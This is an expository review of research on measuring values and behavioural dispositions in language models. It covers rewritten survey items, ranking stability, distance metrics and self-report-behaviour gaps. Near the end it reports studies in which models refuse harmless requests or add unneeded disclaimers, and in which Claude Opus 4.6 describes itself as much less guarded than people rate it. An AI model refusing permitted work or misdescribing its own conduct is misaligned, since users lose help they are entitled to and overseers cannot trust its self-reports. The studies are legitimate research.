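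Missing answers caused some of the differences between languages. When the prompts asked for a general human perspective, GPT-4 gave a usable answer to 92% of the Japanese prompts but only 36% of the Farsi ones. The averages for two languages can therefore differ partly because they cover different questions. Translations can also differ in meaning. The WVS asks how justifiable "having casual sex" is, but the German version refers to frequently changing partners and the Arabic one to sex outside a formal relationship.

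The same study also found that when prompts did not specify a human perspective, GPT-4 sometimes answered that leisure was very important and sometimes that it was not at all important. In the second case, it explained that an AI does not need leisure. Averaging these answers would mix a human's priorities with statements about an AI. The researchers left such prompts out of their main analysis.

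A large difference between a model's scores in two languages may depend on one particular wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic and a social axis. The difference between GPT-3.5's economic scores in two languages was 2.125 points with the official wording and −0.031 with paraphrased questions. Across the models as a whole, however, differences between languages persisted.

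### When scores move but rankings hold

The strongest evidence for stability concerns rankings. *GYROval* gave twenty models 224 scenarios, each with a choice between two reasonable actions. It scored each model on two scales, the share of its choices that favored secular over sacred values and the share that favored personal freedom over obedience. The scenarios cover seven topics and four roles, in which the model advises a user, acts for a user, chooses on someone's behalf or judges someone's behavior.

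Scores depended heavily on the model's role. On average, models chose the secular or freedom-oriented action in 57% of the scenarios where they acted for a user and 80% of those where they judged somebody else. Scores varied almost as much by topic, from 55% for science to 76% for family. A score of 65% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios produced it.

To find out whether the order of the models also changed, the researchers used Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical. Suppose that four roles rank three models as follows:

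| Model | Role 1 | Role 2 | Role 3 | Role 4 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

If the roles had nothing in common, the sums would tend to be close to their average of 8. If the roles agreed perfectly, the sums would be 4, 8 and 12. When there are no ties, W compares the actual spread with the largest possible one:

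W = sum of squared distances from the average ÷ largest possible value

Here W is (3² + 0² + 3²) ÷ (4² + 0² + 4²) = 18 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.56. Random rankings give an average W of 1 divided by the number of rankings, which is 0.25 for four roles and 0.5 for two. A W of 0.56 is therefore well above the random average with four rankings but only slightly above it with two.

Across the four roles, *GYROval* reports a W of 0.74 for the freedom scale and 0.51 for the secular one, both well above chance. The models at the top and bottom mostly stayed there, but some in the middle moved a long way, such as T-lite, which ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another. Some movement is unavoidable because each role has its own scenarios. *GYROval* estimates that perfectly stable models would produce an average correlation between rankings of 0.80 on the freedom scale and 0.56 on the secular one. The observed correlations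 were 0.65 and 0.35.

Changing the language made less difference. Eleven models answered the same scenarios in English and Russian, and their scores differed by about 3 percentage points on average. W was 0.95 on the freedom scale and 0.90 on the secular scale. An earlier study by the same team, which used short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, often found larger differences between languages than between models. The researchers think the detailed scenarios made the answers more consistent, but the two studies also used different models and measured different values.

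GYROval did not reword its scenarios, so it can't show that rankings stay the same after rewording. It also kept each scenario's two options in the same order. The secular or freedom-oriented option came second in 91.5% of the scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically. A model that favors the second option would therefore score high in every role, which would make the rankings look stable. A pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers no longer have its details and plan to repeat the scenarios with the options swapped.

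*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the effects of rewording with those of changing the deployment context, the setting in which a model works. Rewording produced a significant change in 10% of the tests of individual decisions, compared with 37% for context, and its average effect on rankings was about a third as large. This supports treating careful paraphrases as a minor source of error, at least for the choices the study examined. But replacing four answers with one statement is a much larger change than a paraphrase that keeps the same choice.

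Rankings on other tasks have been less stable. *GYROval* cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which W fell below 0.55 for 10 of 25 tasks when the prompt template changed. For 15 of the tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced negatively correlated rankings. Stability also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. The models in *GYROval* scored from 55% to 84% overall, so a change of a few points seldom moved the highest below the lowest. If two models score 64% and 66%, a rewrite that raises the first by 3 points and leaves the second unchanged reverses their order.

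## Can scores on rewritten items be compared with human survey answers?

Researchers often compare a language model's answers to rewritten items with human answers to the originals. This assumes that people would have answered the rewritten items as the conversion implies. For example, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored three models' answers for individualism on a five-point scale and subtracted a reference score for each country, based on the WVS. The models appeared to be 0.76 points more individualist, on average, than people in the same countries.

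A gap like this is the sum of two quantities:

reported gap = (model's score on the rewritten item − people's score on it) + conversion error

conversion error = people's score on the rewritten item − the score that the conversion assigns to them

The error introduced by rewriting an item doesn't depend on the model, so testing the model more often won't reduce it, and significance tests on the model's answers can't detect it. The size of this error is usually unknown because people have answered only the original item.

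Suppose that a model plays a range of Americans and agrees with "I feel very secure these days" in 30% of conversations. The model seems 18 points too secure compared with the 12% of Americans who answered "very secure" to Q131 in 2017. If a researcher also counts the Americans who answered "quite secure", the model seems 35 points too insecure. If one American in ten agreed with every statement and the rest agreed only if they felt very secure, 20.8% would agree, and the gap would be 9 points.

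A constant conversion error would not affect the difference between GPT-5.4's gap in the individualism study (+0.92) and Gemini 2.5 Flash's (+0.46), but it can change which country a model seems to resemble. Suppose two countries average 2.0 and 3.0 on the original item and a model scores 2.8 on the rewritten one. The model looks closer to the second country. But if the new wording raises everyone's answers by 0.6, people in the two countries would average 2.6 and 3.6 on the rewritten item, so the model would be closer to the first.

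Researchers can avoid conversion error by keeping the original items. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with 50,116 European Social Survey respondents, using the same 21 portraits those respondents had answered.

### People who answered both versions

A few researchers have given both versions to the same people. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned ten WVS measures into scenarios with two options. For example, a question about the importance of religion becomes a decision about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They rescaled the probability that a model assigned to one option to the range of the original answers. On a ten-point question, a probability of 0.7 becomes 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3. They then placed the models on a cultural map alongside countries.

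Two people and a language model checked 300 of the scenarios for fit with the World Values Survey topic, neutrality and realism, and 296 passed by majority vote. But when 65 Vietnamese participants completed the ten original measures and 30 scenarios, their answers to the two did not always agree. The correlation between participants' original answers and their choices in the matching scenarios was 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority, 0.57 for homosexuality and 0.41 for independence in children. It was close to zero for abortion and −0.30 for trust, so choices in the trust scenarios tended to contradict the survey answers.

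Dang and colleagues report significant results for six of the ten constructs. These include trust, where the relation was in the opposite direction from the one expected, and abortion, which was significant in a different analysis. With only 65 people, the study could have missed some real relations. For other constructs, the scenarios asked about something different from the survey. The happiness scenarios, for example, set happiness against duty, whereas the survey asks people how happy they are.

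Even a high correlation wouldn't justify rescaling probabilities into survey ratings, because people who average 7.3 on the survey may not choose the corresponding option 70% of the time. For Vietnam, the participants' own scenario choices would be a better baseline because they need no conversion, but a fair comparison would require a larger and more representative sample.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected such a baseline in the United States. Ten models and 47 people answered the 40-item PVQ and also chose between actions in everyday problems taken from Reddit, where each action expressed one of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers then correlated the average scores for the ten values.

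| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People and models, both on the PVQ | 0.91 |
| People and models, both on the scenarios | 0.99 |
| People on the PVQ and on the scenarios | 0.41 |
| Models on the PVQ and on the scenarios | 0.32 |

Changing the questionnaire affected the results far more than replacing people with models. A researcher who had compared the models' scenario choices with people's PVQ answers could easily have mistaken a difference between the questionnaires for one between models and people. These correlations reflect only the order and spacing of ten average scores. They don't capture the models' higher scores or the large differences among people, whose pairwise correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

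### Strong statements and borrowed weights

In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Friedman and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of a model's free text with WVS answers. They asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to answer as people of various ages from eight countries. Their entailment model then compared each reply with five traditional statements, such as "God is very important in my life", and five opposites, such as "God is irrelevant to my life". A reply scored +1 if it resonated with a statement, −1 if it conflicted and 0 if it was neutral.

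The researchers combined these scores into a position on a scale from traditional to secular values. The weights were factor loadings from an earlier analysis of survey answers, which express how closely each item is related to the scale. They ranged from 0.51 for respect for authority to 0.70 for the importance of God. When the researchers used both statements for a value, they halved its loading. With negative numbers for traditional positions, the contribution of one value is

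(loading ÷ 2) × (score on the secular statement − score on the traditional statement)

The reply "God is moderately important to me" conflicts with both statements about God. The table shows how much three replies would contribute to the score. Where only one statement is used, it gets the full loading.

| Reply | Traditional statement only | Secular statement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| God is very important to me | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
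| God is moderately important to me | +0.70 | −0.70 | 0 |
| God is irrelevant to me | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 |

A moderate believer gets the same score as someone for whom God is irrelevant if only the traditional statement is used, and looks devout if only the secular one is used. Benkler and colleagues found this pattern throughout their data, so they used both statements in their main analysis. Using both puts the moderate reply in the middle, at 0, but a reply that God is "quite important" may also conflict with both statements and score 0. A survey respondent who chose 8 out of 10, however, would be well towards the traditional end, because the researchers spread the human answers between −1 and 1.

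A score of 0 can also mean different things for survey respondents and the model. A respondent scores 0 by giving a middle answer, but a model's reply scores 0 on abortion if it never mentions abortion. The main analysis of the model used only replies to a broad question about a person's fundamental beliefs, practices and aspirations. Religious people may also be more likely to bring up God than people who give religion little thought, which would make free replies look more traditional than answers to a direct question.

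The model looked more traditional than people in most groups, especially for secular countries. On a scale from −3.03 to +3.03, its typical error was 0.16 for Venezuela and 2.18 for Japan. The scoring may have contributed to this, but measuring how much would require scoring free replies from real people in the same way. The model could also have a small error for a country and still miss the differences between groups within it. For Nigeria the error was only 0.31, but the model's scores explained about 1% of the variation between age and sex groups, compared with 80% for Americans.

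Borrowing the loadings adds another assumption, because a loading describes answers in a particular format. Suppose that survey answers follow a bell curve and that a researcher replaces them with acceptance or rejection of a strong statement. If a share p of people accept it, then

new loading = old loading × h ÷ √(p(1 − p))

where h is the height of the standard bell curve at the dividing line. If half of all people accept the statement, the loading falls to 80% of its old value, and if one in ten do, to 58%. The loading for God could therefore drop from 0.70 to 0.41 while the loading for national pride drops from 0.60 to 0.48, which would reverse their order. Free text could change the loadings further. In a short reply, for example, someone who writes about God has less room to write about their country, which could weaken the correlation between the two topics.

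The borrowed weights probably distorted the scores very little here, because all five are similar and the weighted sum is close to a simple sum. The treatment of moderate replies and unmentioned topics is a more serious problem.

### Statements that respondents never saw

Jiang and colleagues attribute statements to about 93,000 WVS respondents who never saw them, which assumes that respondents would have chosen the statements matched to their survey answers. This assumption is fairly safe for Q131, because choosing among the four statements is almost the same task as answering the question. It is less safe for the ten-point questions that became four statements.

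In 2024, the researchers tested how well models could predict the answers of 800 people, usually from 200 of each person's other statements. They used both the coarse "polar" statements and the more detailed "refined" ones.

| Method | Polar | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
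| Llama 3.1 8B with 200 statements | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Best version of Llama trained on the data | 74.7% | 60.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 28 points lower on the refined statements than on the polar ones, although the people and their survey answers were the same. Having more statements to choose from explains only part of the drop, because GPT-4o's lead over random guessing also fell, from 18 points to 8. GPT-4o came close to the accuracy of always picking the most common answer on the polar statements but was 13 points below it on the refined ones.

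The form of the statements also changed other conclusions. GPT-4o beat the untrained Llama model on polar statements but lost to it on refined ones. The polar results suggest that 200 statements about a person's values helped GPT-4o more than demographic facts did, while the refined results suggest the opposite.

Newer results are hard to compare with these. *ExpertIVS* (2026) describes a system that used Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict individuals' values with 57.4% accuracy, without information about their views on the topic in question. It was less accurate on topics where people's answers were more divided. The choice of questions can therefore raise or lower accuracy whatever the model, so the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer is a useful baseline.

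### How far apart are two sets of answers?

Researchers who compare whole populations need a measure of distance between two sets of answers. Three common ones are:

- **Squared difference:** the square of the gap between the two averages, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **KL divergence:** the sum, over all answers, of human share × log(human share ÷ model share).
- **Wasserstein distance:** the smallest amount by which answers would have to move along the scale to make the two distributions identical.

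In this invented example, people and three models answer a question with Q131's four options.

| | Very secure | Quite secure | Not very secure | Not at all secure | Squared difference | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | | | |
| Model A | 50% | 42% | 6% | 2% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Model B | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 0.04 | 1.17 | 0.20 |
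| Model C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 0.36 | 1.17 | 0.60 |

Model A's average matches the human average exactly, so the squared difference doesn't show that the model gives far fewer extreme answers. KL divergence from the human answers is the same for models B and C, although most of B's answers are one step from the most common human answer and most of C's are at the other end of the scale. In *WORLDVALUESBENCH*, Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) preferred the Wasserstein distance for this reason.

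Zhao and colleagues' results also depend heavily on the threshold for a good match. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within 0.2 of the human answers on 75% of their questions, but within 0.1 on only 33%. Model B would narrowly miss the 0.2 threshold, even though it gives the most common human answer only one-seventh as often as people do.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared squared differences and KL divergence on 143 WVS items, using four small models. The correlation between the two measures was 0.47 overall, 0.28 for Llama 3 and 0.83 for Mistral, so the abstract's description of it as weak fits Llama 3 better than Mistral.

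The way a model produced its answers could matter even more. Mistral's average squared difference from Americans was 0.022 when it explained its reasoning first and Libovický sampled many replies, but 0.188 when it always produced the most probable next word. The difference between Americans and Britons was 0.009, and the largest difference between any two countries studied was 0.069, between Germany and Iran. The same model could therefore seem as close to Americans as another Western population, or further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

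Libovický also changed the survey questions slightly, replacing "your life" with "human life" so that the models would not refuse to answer. The models therefore judged how important family is in general, while survey respondents had said how important it was to them.

More recent models may be less sensitive to these settings. *GYROval* found that sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, hardly affected the values models expressed. Models also made the same choice with and without reasoning in 90–97% of cases. However, *GYROval* uses two-option scenarios and varied the temperature only within developers' recommended ranges.

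### Similar averages, different patterns

All three distance measures treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Scores could match the average human answer to both questions without matching the relation between them.

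To test this, Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, both across survey respondents and across repeated conversations with a model. The distance between these tables of correlations was 0.64 to 0.95 for pairs of countries, but 1.17 to 2.13 for models compared with Americans. Mistral was at a distance of 1.62 from the population whose average answers were closest to its own, and its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's were.

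People differ from each other because of their upbringing, faith and circumstances, but conversations with the same model differ only by chance. This is a problem for anyone who treats repeated conversations as a sample of respondents. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that a model can't represent a population unless it reproduces the correlations between people's answers. A researcher who only wants a model's average answer doesn't need those correlations.

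Giving each simulated person a profile doesn't solve the problem, according to the Lithuanian study *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026). It used a survey in which 263 employees had answered 68 items about organizational change, engagement and performance at work. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the same items and asked them to answer as 100 of these employees, based on facts such as age, education and job. The survey doesn't measure values, but the models and employees answered the same items, so errors from rewriting can't explain the differences between their answers.

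The researchers combined five kinds of similarity into a score from 0 to 1, including how well the answers matched and whether groups such as managers differed in the same way. Real answers from the 100 employees scored 0.89 against the full sample. The best model scored 0.81. A purely statistical method scored 0.82, but it had the advantage of learning the pattern of human answers from the other 163 employees. The best model scores higher than this method if relations between constructs and differences between groups are given more weight.

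The models used less of the answer scale than people did. A typical employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a simulated employee. If a model shrinks every answer towards the middle of a five-point scale in this proportion, a human average of 4.5 becomes about 4.0 and one of 1.5 becomes about 2.0. The items keep their order, but the model seems less positive than people about the first item and more positive about the second. Acquiescence was a smaller problem, since most models agreed only slightly more than people did.

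The simulated answers also distinguished less clearly between constructs. On a common test, 67% of subscale pairs were too alike in the simulated answers, compared with 33% in the human ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also fitted a formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement to human data, and it explained 28% of the variation in performance among real employees. When fitted to simulated answers, the formula did worse on average than predicting the same performance for everyone, although it worked as well as the human version for four of the 37 models.

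Similar problems arise with personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which three models' answers lacked the structure found in people's answers, even where the usual reliability index looked acceptable. *Position* (2025) treats measurement equivalence as necessary for comparing models with people. Using identical items doesn't guarantee equivalence.

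### What the builders' reasons support

Jiang and colleagues argue that a uniform format lets researchers use the same measure of accuracy throughout. It also keeps a model's difficulty with a particular format from affecting the results. These are good reasons to use one format when comparing models with each other or with a simple baseline, because every method is tested on the same task.

Questions in the same format can still differ in difficulty. On the polar statements, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79% for happiness and 30% for the postmaterialist questions. Random guessing would score 50% for happiness and 25% for the postmaterialist questions, so the raw difference overstates how much harder the postmaterialist questions were.

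The gradations in the refined statements are not just noise, although the builders' concern about noise is plausible for a ten-point scale. Dividing accuracy on the refined statements by accuracy on the polar ones gives a rough estimate of how often a method that picks the right side also picks the right degree. This is 75% for always choosing the most common answer and 81% for the best trained model, so a person's other answers contain some information about how strongly they hold a view. GPT-4o's 56% was lower than the 61% for random guessing, perhaps because it favored degrees that people seldom choose.

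The builders' third reason is natural language. Jiang and colleagues think that full sentences convey meaning better than fragmented survey questions, and Benkler and colleagues point out that free text is what users read. Both arguments support studying how models respond to such text. But a more natural task often differs more from the survey question, which makes the human survey answers a riskier baseline.

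Collecting new human answers need not be expensive. Huang and colleagues recruited 55 people for a questionnaire that took about two hours, at a total cost of roughly $1,300. When they repeated some scenarios, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time, so it would be unreasonable to expect perfect agreement from a model.

Researchers who can't collect new answers can still calculate how large a conversion error would explain their result. An error of 0.46 points on a five-point scale would explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's individualism gap. In the Dutch experiments with positive and negative wordings, replacing "personal" with "impersonal" shifted the average by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 on a five-point scale. An error of that size would account for most of Gemini's gap but less than half of GPT-5.4's.

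## Do scores on rewritten items predict what a model does?

Ren and colleagues give an example in which a language model's rating of a statement disagrees with its advice on the same matter. They prefer to measure advice because users may act on it, so ValueBench turns statements into "Should I...?" questions. They also write that there is "no evident correlation" between the two kinds of response. Their example doesn't establish how often the two differ.

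In Schwartz's definition, a value holds across situations and guides action. If a model rates caution highly but advises a user to take a risk, it is unclear which response expresses the model's value, or whether either does. The advice may suit a user who is already too cautious. The rating may reflect how assistants learn to describe themselves. Or the model may have no stable leaning either way. A short answer to "Should I take more risks?" is useful for prediction only if the model leans the same way in longer, messier requests.

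Researchers can test prediction within a model, by checking whether its advice favors the values it rates highest, or between models, by checking whether the models that rate a value highest also favor it most. The two tests can give different results. Suppose model A rates security at 5 and power at 3, and favors them in 70% and 30% of relevant cases. Model B rates them at 4 and 2, but favors them in 80% and 40%. Each model's ratings correctly predict that it favors security over power, but comparing the two models' ratings would wrongly predict that A favors security more than B does.

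### Ratings, choices and free answers

In *STONIC* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues tested models in three ways on the same 5,144 situations. The situations came from four existing collections and included everyday dilemmas, requests for advice and conflicts over the use of AI. Each came with two or five possible responses. A model first rated every response separately, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It then chose between pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders. Finally, it wrote its own answer without seeing any options.

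The study covered 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Only 17 produced enough usable ratings and choices to compare. Of the other 18, 14 were base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants. Base models often did not follow the answer format.

To find out whether ratings predicted choices, the researchers calculated

effect = share of choices that went to the higher-rated response − 0.5

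A tie in the ratings counted as half, and each collection had equal weight. Ten of the 17 configurations met every criterion for a reliable effect. Their median effect was 0.228, so a typical configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The effects for the remaining seven were also positive in all four collections and statistically significant, so these seven must have failed the requirement for enough usable answers in every collection. They are therefore not evidence that ratings fail to predict choices.

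A model can choose consistently and still show different values depending on how it is asked. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. When it compared the responses in pairs, it chose a different one every time that one appeared. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce attorney and a plan for regaining control.

To compare values more generally, Chetvergov and colleagues used other models to identify which of Schwartz's ten values each response supported. This gave each configuration three value profiles, one each for ratings, choices and free answers. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence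 and security in the free answers.

### How much depends on the scoring model?

The correlation of 0.43 should be read with caution because a scoring model had to convert the free answers into values. The main scoring model detected no value in 47% of the answers, while another, FULCRA, detected several values in 96%. Each matched yet another scoring model on the leading value in only about a third of the answers.

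Three people also labeled 200 of the answers and agreed moderately with one another. FULCRA came closest to the majority's labels on the 91 answers that the researchers could compare, but the main correlations used a different scoring model.

Scoring errors make a correlation look weaker. If free answers matched the ratings as well as the choices did, with a correlation of 0.73, the measured correlation would still fall to 0.43 if the free-answer profiles had a reliability of about 0.35 and the rating profiles contained no error (0.73 × √0.35 ≈ 0.43). Ratings and choices also use the same written responses and value labels, so a wrong label affects both profiles alike and may make them look more similar. The drop from 0.73 to 0.43 is therefore weak evidence that models express different values when they write freely.

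None of the 35 configurations had enough scorable text in all four collections to meet the study's standard for claiming that two forms share a value profile. Chetvergov and colleagues treat the question as unanswered and decline to average the three forms into one score. An average would hide disagreement between the forms, since a model that ranks security first in ratings, fifth in choices and ninth in free answers would have the same average rank as one that ranks it fifth in all three.

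However, models preferred their free answers in a later test, so those answers are not just random slips. The researchers had models choose between their own earlier answer and the ready-made responses. They scored each comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the ready-made response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the criteria for this test preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. A model would get this score if it chose its own answer in 85% of comparisons, chose the ready-made response in 6%, and changed its choice with the order in 9%. The preference may not come from values, because a model's own answer may also fit the situation better or be written in a more familiar style.

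### Comparing questionnaires with likely responses

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ. They then calculated how likely each model was to write certain ready-made responses to real users' questions, rather than scoring free text. Earlier research had used human answers to link these responses to values. A model's score for security, for instance, was the average log-probability of the responses linked to security.

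The two questionnaires ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. Their correlations with the ranking from the response probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28. For the longer questionnaire, this correlation ranged from −0.08 for one model to 0.72 for another. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the response probabilities than on the longer questionnaire. The other differences followed no common pattern, so researchers couldn't correct the questionnaire scores with a standard adjustment.

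Adding up log-probabilities gives longer responses lower scores, so a value could rank low because its responses are long. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis using the average log-probability per word fragment, and the questionnaires still agreed better with each other than with the response probabilities.

People's PVQ scores did predict which responses they identified with, even among participants whose data the researchers had not used to link responses to values. But people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts, while the models' scores came from how likely they were to write it. This difference in task may explain part of the contrast between people and models.

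In the Reddit study by Huang and colleagues, people's own PVQ answers agreed only modestly with their choices, so we shouldn't expect a perfect match in models. The ten models' choice profiles were also almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, so no questionnaire could have predicted much about how their priorities differed. When the prompt wording changed, the models' PVQ scores varied by an average of 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for their choices.

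### Do models that score higher behave differently?

When models do behave differently, researchers can check whether a questionnaire ranks them in the same order as their behavior does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established human scales for sexism, racism and moral beliefs. GPT-5 rephrased the items, and two researchers corrected its versions. Most models gave the same answer to the original and rephrased items about as often as 150 Americans did. Reversing the answer options changed the models' answers far more often, and one model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale.

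As expected, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores did not predict how models performed on practical tasks. The researchers measured sexism by counting gender-stereotyped words in reference letters, and racism by comparing the neighborhoods that models recommended to Black and white users who were moving house. In both tasks, models with lower scores tended to show more bias. On the moral scales, the correlations between scores and the models' advice were negative or weakly positive.

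The mismatch may arise partly because safety training leads models to reject openly sexist statements without changing the adjectives they use in a letter. Each task also covers only one way a bias could appear. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but often described women as warm and generous. Such descriptions can harm a job applicant, but they are quite different from a belief that women seek power over men. The results are a strong reason not to use the scales to predict bias in these tasks, but the scales may still predict other behavior.

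Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, kept the behavior closer to the questionnaire. They first rewrote statements about oneself as statements about advice, which removed an ambiguity that a direct conversion can create. If a user asks whether to sleep before an exam or help a friend study, a model that puts itself "in another's shoes" could side with the user or with the friend. The rewritten statement specifies whose perspective the user should consider. The researchers dropped statements that make no sense as advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", and kept 155 of 260.

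They then turned each statement into scenarios with two opposing actions. They kept the 2,262 scenarios that three people agreed were real dilemmas with actions that fitted the statement. Twenty-five models gave free-form advice on these scenarios, and another model identified which action each response recommended.

The models' descriptions of themselves still predicted their advice poorly, even with closely matched content. For example, they often endorsed thinking before acting but recommended impulsive actions. Their advice was also much more uniform than people's preferences. When the ten people who judged a scenario were evenly split, a model typically recommended the same action in more than 90% of its attempts. A moderate questionnaire score would be a poor guide to such advice even if it pointed in the right direction.

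### A questionnaire written for language models

These failures may occur because human constructs such as "assertive" miss how models differ, even if models describe themselves accurately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with 300 new items about how language models behave, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. Based on their answers, the items formed five groups, called responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity, and the items in each group agreed closely.

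The models also responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14, even though people agreed well about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6's own answers placed it far below the average model on guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average.

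Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises it to 0.71, but with only 25 models, the uncorrected correlation is compatible with zero.

The questionnaire contained both direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies, but the two forms ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07. This casts doubt on the assumption that a scenario is a more realistic version of the same item.

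The study also found that the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was just large enough to be statistically significant in a single test, so it may not hold up. If it does, a researcher who checked a questionnaire only against another model's ratings would overestimate how well it predicts what people notice.

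### Choosing items by how people answer them

Researchers can also start with realistic text and find out which values it measures, which avoids the risk that rewriting a questionnaire will change its meaning. In *Value Portrait* (2025), Han, Choi and colleagues collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columns or Reddit, and GPT-4o wrote five varied responses to each. The researchers then asked 681 people how similar the responses were to their own thoughts. About 46 people rated each response, and all participants also completed the 21-item PVQ. A response counted as an item for security, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with participants' security scores on the PVQ.

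This method does not rely on anyone's opinion about which value a text expresses, and such opinions can be a poor guide. Han and colleagues tested samples from two older datasets and found that only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other had the expected relation to people's values. Of the responses GPT-4o wrote for particular values, 11% did. These low percentages don't prove that the older labels misdescribe the texts, because a text can express a value without separating people who hold it strongly from people who don't. For example, almost everyone might identify with a response about protecting a child.

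Some of the new links will be due to chance. Testing 520 responses against ten values gives 5,200 correlations. With 46 raters per response, about 110 of these would reach +0.3 even if no response were related to any value. Song and colleagues counted 286 such links with values in the finished dataset, so chance could account for a sizable minority. Their test on people outside the original analysis suggests that the links are informative as a whole, and averaging over many items reduces the effect of a few bad ones.

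Value Portrait usually has a model rate how similar each response is to its "own thoughts". The content is realistic, but this is the same kind of self-rating that predicted behavior poorly elsewhere. The human data also show only what an item measures in people. A person may identify with a cautious response because they value security, while a model may rate it highly because caution sounds helpful. Value Portrait is a better starting point than an unchecked rewrite, but its scores still need to be compared with what models do.

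### Have models memorized the questionnaires?

Published questionnaires are probably in many models' training data, so a model could repeat answers it has learned to associate with them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in 21 models and four questionnaires, including the 40-item PVQ.

| Task | Average result | Comparison |
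|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number | Similarity of 0.31 to the original | 0.32 for a general description of what the item measures |
| Fill in an item's missing key word | 39% correct | No reliable baseline |
| Name the trait or value that an item measures | Accuracy index of 0.94 out of 1 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Give the answer that produces a requested score | Average error of 0.45 points | 1.73 or 2.17 points for guessing, depending on the scale |

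The first result gives little sign that the average model remembers exact wording. GPT-5 did much better, with a similarity of 0.56 and 79% of key words correct. Han and colleagues interpret the high figures for the last two tasks as evidence of contamination too, but those figures could also come from ordinary reading comprehension. Someone who has never seen the PVQ can recognize that a portrait of a person who wants to be rich measures power, or work out which answer would give a high score. Testing the models on newly written items of the same kind would help separate memory from understanding.

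A model can often tell what an item is about and give the answer that suits a good assistant. Rewriting the item prevents this only if it hides the topic. ValueBench's "Should I have sufficient time for my personal or home life?" has new wording, but its topic is still obvious. Jung and colleagues found that ordinary rephrasing left most answers unchanged, which suggests that the answers didn't depend on memory of the exact words, though the topic may still have been recognizable.

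Song and colleagues rewrote 84 items from the PVQ and a personality test so that the text gave fewer clues about what each item measured. For example, they changed "Is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Models were then somewhat worse at identifying what the items measured, and their answers to items about the same trait or value became less alike. For the personality test, the share of variation in the answers explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24%. For the PVQ, the drop was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could have been due to chance. Agreement with the response probabilities improved on average for both questionnaires.

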